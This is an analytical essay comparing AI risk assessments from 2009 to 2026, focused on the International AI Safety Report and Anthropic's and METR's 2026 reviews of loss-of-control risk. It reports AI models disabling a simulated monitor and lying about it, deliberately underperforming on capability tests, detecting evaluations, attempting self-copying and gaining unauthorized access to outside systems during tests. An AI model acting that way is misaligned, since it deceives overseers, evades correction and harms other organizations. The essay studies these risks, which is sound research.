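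The UK government says the principles behind the AI report drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the UN. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they have no vote on the wording of the AI report.

### From scope to publication

Under rules dated February 2024, the chair of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) has the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, but only if the source is of high quality. They must state where experts agree and explain where and why experts disagree. They may not recommend policies.

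The advisory panel of government and international nominees meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The second full edition went through more rounds of comment. Bengio and colleagues first sent early drafts to outside specialists in each subject. They then sent a complete draft to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers adopted suggestions "where appropriate". The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, and doing the same here would let outsiders judge how much the companies influenced the text.

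*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) acknowledges 96 experts, but only 31 of them led or wrote it. Another 32 were senior advisers, and the remaining 33 were the nominees, some of them officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The writers and advisers held a wide range of views. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of human extinction, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose study of election deepfakes found less harm than many people had feared.

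### Five publications in 21 months

The interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit, in Seoul. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025 and was 298 pages long, according to GRIP's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*.

The International AI Safety Report was out of date when it was published. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any earlier model's in programming and in abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the experts assessed the risks. He admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test he had until recently thought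 out of reach.

Bengio's team began publishing more often because the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual Report", according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). A short update on capabilities and their implications for risk appeared on 15 October 2025, and another on risk management and technical safeguards on 25 November.

The second full report, released in February 2026, covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues dropped the 2025 edition's chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. The main text now ends on page 146 instead of page 214.

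### Loss of control in two editions

The 2021 AI100 panel wrote two sentences about loss of control. The 2025 safety report covered it in ten pages and the 2026 report in eight, so the topic is a good one for seeing what a synthesis can do.

In 2025, Bengio defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". He distinguished active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. The 2026 section covers the passive kind only in a footnote, and a chapter on human autonomy covers part of it. The section focuses on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and separates these from the ordinary misbehaviour of existing systems.

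The choice of definition affects the findings. This high bar makes it easier to defend the 2026 report's statement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later set a lower one. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that breaks into another company's computers before its developers stop it would fall outside the first definition but could arguably fall within the second.

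Much of the 2025 evidence was theoretical or came from simple systems. In one experiment, a program learned to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old location. Bengio also described mathematical models in which most of the goals a capable system might acquire give it a reason to escape supervision. He pointed out that some of these models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely.

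Assuming that all goals are equally likely can greatly change the estimated chance that an AI system would resist control. Suppose training could give a system any of ten goals, nine of which would lead it to resist control. If all ten are equally likely, the chance of resistance is 90%. If training makes the harmless goal 100 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 9/109, or about 8%.

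A year later, Bengio and colleagues could cite tests on leading models. One model, instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated monitoring system and later made false statements about it. Some models scored worse than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. More reassuringly, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to copy themselves, and they lost track of long tasks.

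In 2025 Bengio asked whether a system would have the abilities to undermine control and whether it would use them. The 2026 report also considered where people deploy the system. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, whereas the same model with access to cloud computing has many.

The 2025 report describes three groups of experts. One considers loss of control implausible, another considers it likely, and the third considers it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The report gives no references for this description, so readers cannot look up who belongs to which group. The 2026 report describes two groups, citing six works for those who find human extinction plausible and four for those who do not. The second group argues that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio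 and colleagues then call loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity, which is close to the view of the third group in the 2025 report.

Neither section puts a number on the likelihood, although surveys had been collecting numbers for years. But the 2025 section does forecast that systems were unlikely to develop the necessary abilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule this out. This conditional forecast is more useful than the AAAI panel's "low likelihood" because a reader can check how fast progress has been.

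In 2025, Bengio asked for more tests of existing systems, more realistic mathematics, and work on which abilities would be enough for a system to escape control. By 2026 researchers had run many more tests, but nobody had settled which abilities would be enough. Bengio and colleagues still wanted detailed analysis of how a loss of control might unfold. They also wanted to know when a model becomes dangerous enough to require safeguards, and whether the misbehaviour seen in laboratories would grow with capability. A year of research had produced much better evidence about what models do, but it had not made the likelihood of the worst outcome much clearer. The 2025 and 2026 editions both describe the danger's "likelihood, nature, and timing" as "unusually ambiguous".

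### The assessments compared

These tables set the safety report beside the earlier assessments. The first covers who wrote each one and what they based it on.

| Assessment | Convener | Authors and disciplines | Sources cited | Comments on drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | AAAI's president | 25 panelists, nearly all computer scientists | Hardly any | None on record |
| *Research priorities*, 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 3, from AI, physics and AI safety | Research literature | Conference attendees |
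| AI100, 2016 | Standing Committee | 17, mostly AI researchers | Footnotes | The panel's own revisions |
| *Malicious Use*, 2018 | Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge | 26, from AI, security and policy | Research literature and news | Workshop participants |
| AI100, 2021 and 2026 | Standing Committee | 17, then 12; about half of the 2021 panel trained outside computer science | Over 300 footnotes in 2021 | Standing Committee |
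| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Governments at the Bletchley summit | About 100 contributors, from computer science, economics, law and other fields | Over 700 references in each | Government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society |

The second covers how each one dealt with disagreement, uncertainty and the worst outcomes.

| Assessment | Dissent | Uncertainty | Time between editions | Place of catastrophic risk |
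|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Refers to "some" panelists | Words such as "low likelihood" | Single report | Main topic of one subgroup, which was skeptical |
| *Research priorities*, 2015 | Leaves the size of the danger open | No estimates | Single report | Half of the agenda |
| AI100, 2016 | None reported | "Likely" and "unlikely" | First in a series | A brief reassurance |
| *Malicious Use*, 2018 | Reports some disagreement, without names | "Plausible" within five years | Single report | Deliberate attacks only |
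| AI100, 2021 and 2026 | The 2021 panel settled differences in private | Words such as "emerging" | Five years | Two sentences on loss of control in 2021; a short warning in the 2026 takeaways |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Describes opposing views; nominees may add objections | Separates agreed from disputed points; adds forecasts and scenarios in 2026 | About a year, with shorter updates | Sections on loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons |

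Citations and outside review increased a great deal between 2009 and 2026, but the way the assessments expressed uncertainty changed much less. Even the safety report, which used capability forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, mostly describes its risks in words rather than numbers.

How much space assessments gave to catastrophic risk depended more on what the convener asked about than on the year, and it did not grow steadily. The Future of Life Institute and the governments that met at Bletchley asked about safety, while AI100's committee asked about daily life.

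### Why the methods changed

In 2009, the AAAI panelists could debate whether a machine might escape human control, but they had no machine on which to test the idea, because a program built only to play chess cannot attempt to deceive its supervisor. A general-purpose model can attempt any task described to it, so different research groups can give the same model the same test and compare results. Bengio and colleagues reported, for example, that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the flaws in real software.

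Those tests produced a body of published research. The 2026 section on loss of control adds more than 60 references not cited earlier in the report. A few are old, including warnings by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, but the section relies mainly on recent experiments. In 2009 there was little research of this kind to summarise, and the grants that followed the 2015 research agenda helped to start it.

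Before 2023, researchers mostly chose their own subjects and then looked for officials who would read the result. After the Bletchley summit, governments asked for an agreed account of the science before they negotiated with each other, and they supplied staff. The UN has since adopted this approach, and its panel of 40 experts published a preliminary report in July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

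A report every five years suited a slow field, but the intervals shortened because progress sped up. The 2026 safety report found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks that take less than ten minutes a year earlier.

Of these causes, government demand probably did the most to shape the form of the safety report. AI100's 2026 panel had the same models to test that year and much of the same literature to read, but it still relied on a dozen authors answering a fixed list of questions. The difference was that the panel had not been asked to brief thirty governments. Evidence synthesis has therefore not replaced the older methods. AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2025, and the safety report uses expert forecasts where published research is lacking.

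### What the gains cost

The main gain is that readers can check claims. When the 2016 AI100 panel made a remark about superhuman robots, Stuart Russell could only complain that it gave no argument. A reader who now doubts that models score worse on purpose can look up the three studies cited by Bengio and colleagues and criticise the studies' design. Wider authorship also helps, because an economist can object to a computer scientist's assumptions about jobs before the report comes out. But some of the same people keep taking part. The 2026 advisers included Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda, and Vincent Conitzer, a former chair of AI100's Standing Committee. Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe, who wrote the 2018 report with others, informally reviewed parts of the 2026 report.

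Few ministers will read a 298-page report, so most depend on the summary, where a careful account of three experiments can shrink to half a sentence. The shorter 2026 edition partly solves this problem, but it does so by leaving out subjects such as bias and privacy that already affect many people. Bengio and colleagues anticipated this concern, explaining that the UN panel and others would cover the broader effects. That division of labour is reasonable as long as officials read the report and the other work.

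The 2026 report says that the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year, so a figure that was accurate when the evidence closed in December 2025 would be too low by that factor a year later. Short updates reduce the delay between collecting evidence and publishing it, but they leave less time for checking. The UN panel published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face within months of the incident, as an "advance unedited version".

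More frequent publication cannot reveal results that companies keep to themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and in 2025 Bengio warned that commercial interests may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. Tests are also becoming less reliable, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If the models in a hundred studies all behaved better than they would in ordinary use, a synthesis of those studies will have the same bias.

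The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. This describes the difficulty well, but the report's rules forbid recommendations, so it cannot recommend how much evidence officials should require. The AAAI chairs had been willing to recommend defences against intelligent malware "in advance of evidence", and a minister might find that more helpful than a balanced account of the uncertainties.

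When dozens of reviewers from governments and companies read a text, its wording tends towards phrases that none of them objects to. "Some experts" is a safe phrase, but it hides whether they are five people or half the field. The chair's final say limits this problem because no reviewer can insist on a change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed giving governments more say by letting an advisory council to the UN panel amend the report's language by a two-thirds vote. This was meant to encourage political support, and members who disagreed could add notes of dissent. Governments may well take a text more seriously if they have voted for it, but 20 members of a 30-member council could rewrite a sentence that the scientists believed to be correct. The safety report's history suggests an advantage in giving governments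 a weaker role. The United States had a nominee on the 2025 advisory panel but none in 2026, and the report still came out. If every government had been required to agree, one reluctant member could have delayed it.

The British government holds the report's copyright and provides its staff, who also advise the chair on whom to appoint as writers. Nothing in the text on loss of control reads like an official position, but a sponsor has more influence over which questions a report covers than over its conclusions. Governments at a safety summit commissioned this one to cover risks, and both full editions state that they do not aim to assess AI's benefits in full, so readers will need other sources to judge whether AI is good for the world on balance.

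The chair's power deserves as much attention as the sponsor's. As chair, Bengio makes the final decisions on everything from scope to phrasing, and he has publicly argued for years that advanced AI may be very dangerous. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI systems without goals of their own, and the 2026 report briefly mentions that approach as one of many potentially promising directions. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies about loss of control should count for less than it would if they had different chairs.

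## How the judgments on catastrophic risk look in 2026

Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments on loss of control, but the groups that wrote in 2009, 2015, 2016 and 2021 had few or none and relied mostly on judgement. Enough has happened since then to check some of what they wrote. The table sorts their main statements into advice and claims about likelihood, timing and existing systems. It omits the 2018 report, which covered only deliberate attacks.

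| Year | Statement | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | An intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control are unlikely | Likelihood | Open, but with less support than in 2009 |
| 2009 | Tell the public so, and turn attention to shorter-term problems | Advice | The first half lacked support; the second half was reasonable |
| 2015 | The chance of machines that surpass people at most mental tasks is not negligible | Likelihood | Right |
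| 2015 | Start research on controlling such machines now | Advice | Right |
| 2016 | AI is not an imminent threat to humankind | Timing | Right |
| 2016 | No machine has lasting goals of its own | Existing systems | Right in 2016, debatable now |
| 2016 | Superhuman robots are probably not even possible | Likelihood | Unsupported then, harder to believe now |
| 2016 | Do not approach AI mainly with fear, which would hold back safety work | Advice | No sign of that effect so far |
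| 2021 | Losing control becomes more concerning as AI improves | Likelihood | Right about the direction, but with no size attached |
| 2021 | Subtler dangers matter more at present | Timing | Reasonable in 2021, doubtful by 2026 |

### What seventeen quiet years prove

AI has not caused a catastrophe since 2009, but this is very weak support for Horvitz and Selman's report that the radical outcomes were unlikely. Suppose one reader of their report put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per decade and another at 10%. The chance of 17 years, or 1.7 decades, without one is 0.99^1.7 ≈ 0.98 on the first estimate and 0.9^1.7 ≈ 0.84 on the second. The years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who found the two estimates equally plausible in 2009 should now give the lower one a probability of about 54%. It would take roughly 240 years without a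 catastrophe to favour it by 10 to 1.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence for the skeptics, because it assumes that the risk was the same every year. No program in 2009 could have escaped its operators' control. Both readers should have expected no catastrophe in the first decade or so, so the absence of one isn't evidence for either view. If the risk began only in 2025, as companies started to rely on agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own), the evidence covers about two years and favours the lower estimate by 1.02 to 1.

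Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. But nobody has a rule for estimating the chance of a large AI failure from a count of small ones. Seismologists can make this kind of estimate for earthquakes because they know that each step up in magnitude makes an earthquake about ten times rarer.

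Two of the likelihood statements are about what machines can become, and these are easier to judge. Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that few researchers would confidently call the chance of broadly superhuman AI negligible. Surveys since then have supported this modest claim. They also cited Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, six years before a probe flew past Venus.

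A year after that warning, the first AI100 panel wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Of all the statements in the table, this one has held up least well, because advances in machine reasoning have made it harder to believe. It could still turn out to be true, since nobody has built such a robot.

The 2021 panel expected concern about losing control of AI to grow as the technology improved, and judging by the 2026 panel's answer, it has. Neither panel gave a number, so the size of the increase is unknown.

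### Do machines have long-term goals now?

The 2016 panel found no imminent threat to humankind. It reasoned that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that nobody was likely to in the near future. The finding was right, since "imminent" can hardly mean more than a few years and ten have passed.

The first half of that reason was true in 2016. Whether it still is depends on which words a reader stresses. Agents can now work on long tasks, within limits. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully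 and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

The goals of such agents are not obviously "self-sustaining" either. A person normally sets the task, and the agent stops when the task is finished. Read strictly, the panel's description may still fit most AI systems in use. But it stopped being true some time ago if a goal counts whenever a machine pursues it through many steps and around obstacles.

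The absence of such goals has turned out to be little comfort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the unauthorized access partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The four cases that Anthropic analysed are evidence that a machine can do something seriously wrong while pursuing a short-term goal that a person gave it. They are not evidence that the model wanted to escape, because someone had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access.

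### Low risk, but for what reason?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a 186-page assessment of the dangers from the company's own models. The section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers do not want, is a chain of numbered claims, which makes it far easier to criticise than the AAAI panel's "low likelihood". The report argues, among other things, that the models probably have no strong ability to act covertly, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that a severe hidden fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

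Four arguments support the last claim. One is that earlier Anthropic models seem not to have had such a fault. Another draws on experiments in which the company deliberately designed training to go wrong. None supports more than "unlikely" by itself, and two support only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how they combine. If each argument halved the odds of a hidden fault and all four were independent, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth of their original level. If all four share a flaw, such as models recognising tests and behaving better in them, the odds may fall by only half. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

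METR's reviewers examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

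The reason for a low estimate matters as much as the estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. If the chances are 1%, 10% and 50%, the overall chance is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If the model's abilities then grow until the first number is 100% and the others stay the same, the overall chance becomes 1 in 20. An assessment that depends on weak abilities therefore goes out of date as the abilities improve, so somebody has to keep checking it.

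The reassurances of 2009 and 2016 also depended on AI systems having weak abilities, but neither group said how long its reassurance would hold. Anthropic does revise its estimate. It most recently raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its second risk report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Is an intelligence explosion less implausible?

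When the AAAI panel expressed skepticism about an intelligence explosion, AI contributed almost nothing to AI research, but that is no longer true. ABC News reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at the company.

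A doubling falls far short of an explosion, because the tenfold speed-up within five years described in the surveys would require the pace of progress to rise by 58% every year (1.58^5 ≈ 10), and one year's doubling does not show whether the pace will keep rising. The figures also concern one company's work on AI, whereas technology as a whole includes drug trials and power stations, which cannot speed up so easily.

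METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk. The review also says Anthropic kept its "low" rating with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further improvement in the models.

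Nobody has shown that the skeptics of 2009 were wrong about an intelligence explosion. But their only visible argument was the slow pace of the field, which they can no longer cite.

### Was it wise to reassure people in 2009?

There is a good case for the half of the panel's advice that favored turning to shorter-term problems. Researchers have limited time, and crime, privacy and legal liability for autonomous systems all became real problems. Researchers also had little to study on longer-term risks, since they had no capable machines to test and the theory of self-improving machines has mattered less than the 2015 agenda suggested. If they had done more research on those risks between 2009 and 2015, some of it would have been about the wrong kind of machine.

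The chairs' reassurance to outsiders is much harder to defend, because they published no real argument for it. The lost research may also have mattered more for the researchers it would have trained than for its results. A student who began a doctorate on AI safety in 2010 would have had twelve years of experience when ChatGPT came out, even if the thesis was obsolete by then.

There appears to be no evidence that the panel's reassurance led any funder to refuse a grant or any researcher to abandon a career. The rush of applications for the 2015 grants suggests that many researchers had been willing to do such work but lacked the funds. However, funds were already scarce before the panel met.

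Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, was also reassuring people about AI. He had promised that it would reflect human values "because it will be us", and in 2010 Hibbard grouped him with the AAAI report when complaining about "calming voices". Nobody can therefore isolate what the panel's 25 computer scientists added in a few pages.

The recorded effects of the panel were to encourage later work, not discourage it. In the preface to *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, AI100's Standing Committee says the impact of the Asilomar meeting helped inspire the century-long study. Russell and colleagues described their 2015 agenda as "a natural continuation" of the panel and similar efforts. Thomas Dietterich, a panelist, later received one of the first grants for AI safety. Most of these accounts come from people close to the panel, and the effects probably owe more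 to its request for research than to its reassurance. Still, the accounts are better evidence than a guess about careers that never happened. The reassurance was unjustified when the chairs published it, but nobody has shown that it did much damage.

The 2016 panel made a stronger claim about the effects of alarm. It predicted that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe. Since 2023, prominent scientists have warned of extinction and governments have held a summit on AI safety. Safety research has grown, and AI development has sped up. This is only a partial test of the prediction, because society as a whole may never have become mainly fearful, but the moderate alarm of recent years has so far helped fund safety research more than it has hindered it.

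### What the participants said afterwards

David McAllester, who chaired the AAAI subgroup on control, distanced himself from its message early on. He said that many people had supported the wording about low likelihood, but that he thought nobody should dismiss an AI chain reaction in the next few decades. He added that he was trying as hard as he could to make it happen. Slate Star Codex quotes a newspaper article in which he called machines that design better versions of themselves inevitable and an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

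Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, reported in his 2015 slides that opinion in the field had shifted. He still saw large gaps in what machines could do, such as working out whether "it" means the ball or the table in "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam". Today's language models handle such sentences easily. Selman thought researchers were more likely to agree on safeguards than on bans, and suggested separate AI modules that "watch" over a running system. Companies now do something similar. Anthropic, for example, describes automated monitoring of the AI agents its staff use and lists the limitations of that monitoring.

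Horvitz's account of the panel also changed. In slides from December 2016, he summarized its longer-term findings as "differences" over the rise of superintelligence, a need to study the control of behaviour, and the relevance of containment. His summary left out the panel's overall skepticism, as Barbara Grosz's had the year before, and added containment, which the 2009 report did not mention.

The clearest sign of a change came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. At least five of the 25 AAAI panelists signed it: Horvitz, Selman, McAllester, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman. They included both of the panel's chairs and the head of the subgroup that had recommended reassurance. Kurzweil and Ronald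 Arkin also signed. Arkin had welcomed the 2016 report as a change from "the so-called experts of doom".

People from the other assessments also signed, including Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark from 2015, Erik Brynjolfsson from the 2016 panel and Gillian Hadfield from the 2021 panel. CAIS does not list the people it asked, so a missing name does not show that someone refused.

The signatures are weak evidence of how likely the signers thought extinction was. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* pointed out that the more a statement says, the more likely somebody important will disagree with it. This one gives no probability or date, so people with very different estimates could sign it, as they had signed the 2015 letter. Horvitz and Selman may therefore have believed in 2023, as in 2009, that the worst outcomes were unlikely. But their advice, at least, had changed,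 since it is hard to call extinction a global priority and also advise everyone to turn their attention elsewhere.

In 2024 Horvitz, McIlraith, Peter Stone and Vincent Conitzer listed ten priorities. Three of the four had been AAAI panelists. The group regretted the "growing divide" between people who focus on the short term and those who focus on the long term, and considered both critically important. They wanted researchers to study what causes sudden advances in AI, to simulate catastrophes in advance, and to watch for "inescapable dependencies" on machines as well as a loss of control.

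### The skeptics who have not moved

Andrew Ng, another of the 25, publicly disagreed with the 2023 statement. The threats to humanity that came to his mind were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and he wanted AI to develop faster because he expected it to help address all three. Some years earlier he had compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was mostly that the danger was far off, and it has held up poorly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of misaligned agents already at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

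Stone's position is more careful. He signed the 2024 list, and a year later he still stood by most of the 2016 panel's reassurance. These positions are compatible because a danger can deserve study even if it was not imminent in 2016.

The skeptics have evidence for their view. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, the models they tested still made poor decisions about research, and the incidents of 2026 began when people connected a system to the internet by mistake or supervised it too little. A skeptic can fairly call these ordinary engineering failures that companies learn to fix. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried, accepts part of this. He thinks Anthropic could plausibly fix its operations if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems are beyond those methods.

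Skeptics of catastrophic AI risk and those who worry about it disagree less about the models of 2026 than about what will happen when the models' weaknesses disappear. The skeptics expect safeguards to improve at least as fast as abilities, as they did for aircraft and power stations. Those who worry expect a capable system to find the gaps in its safeguards faster than people can close them. Evidence from weak models cannot settle this, because both sides predict that weak models will do little harm.
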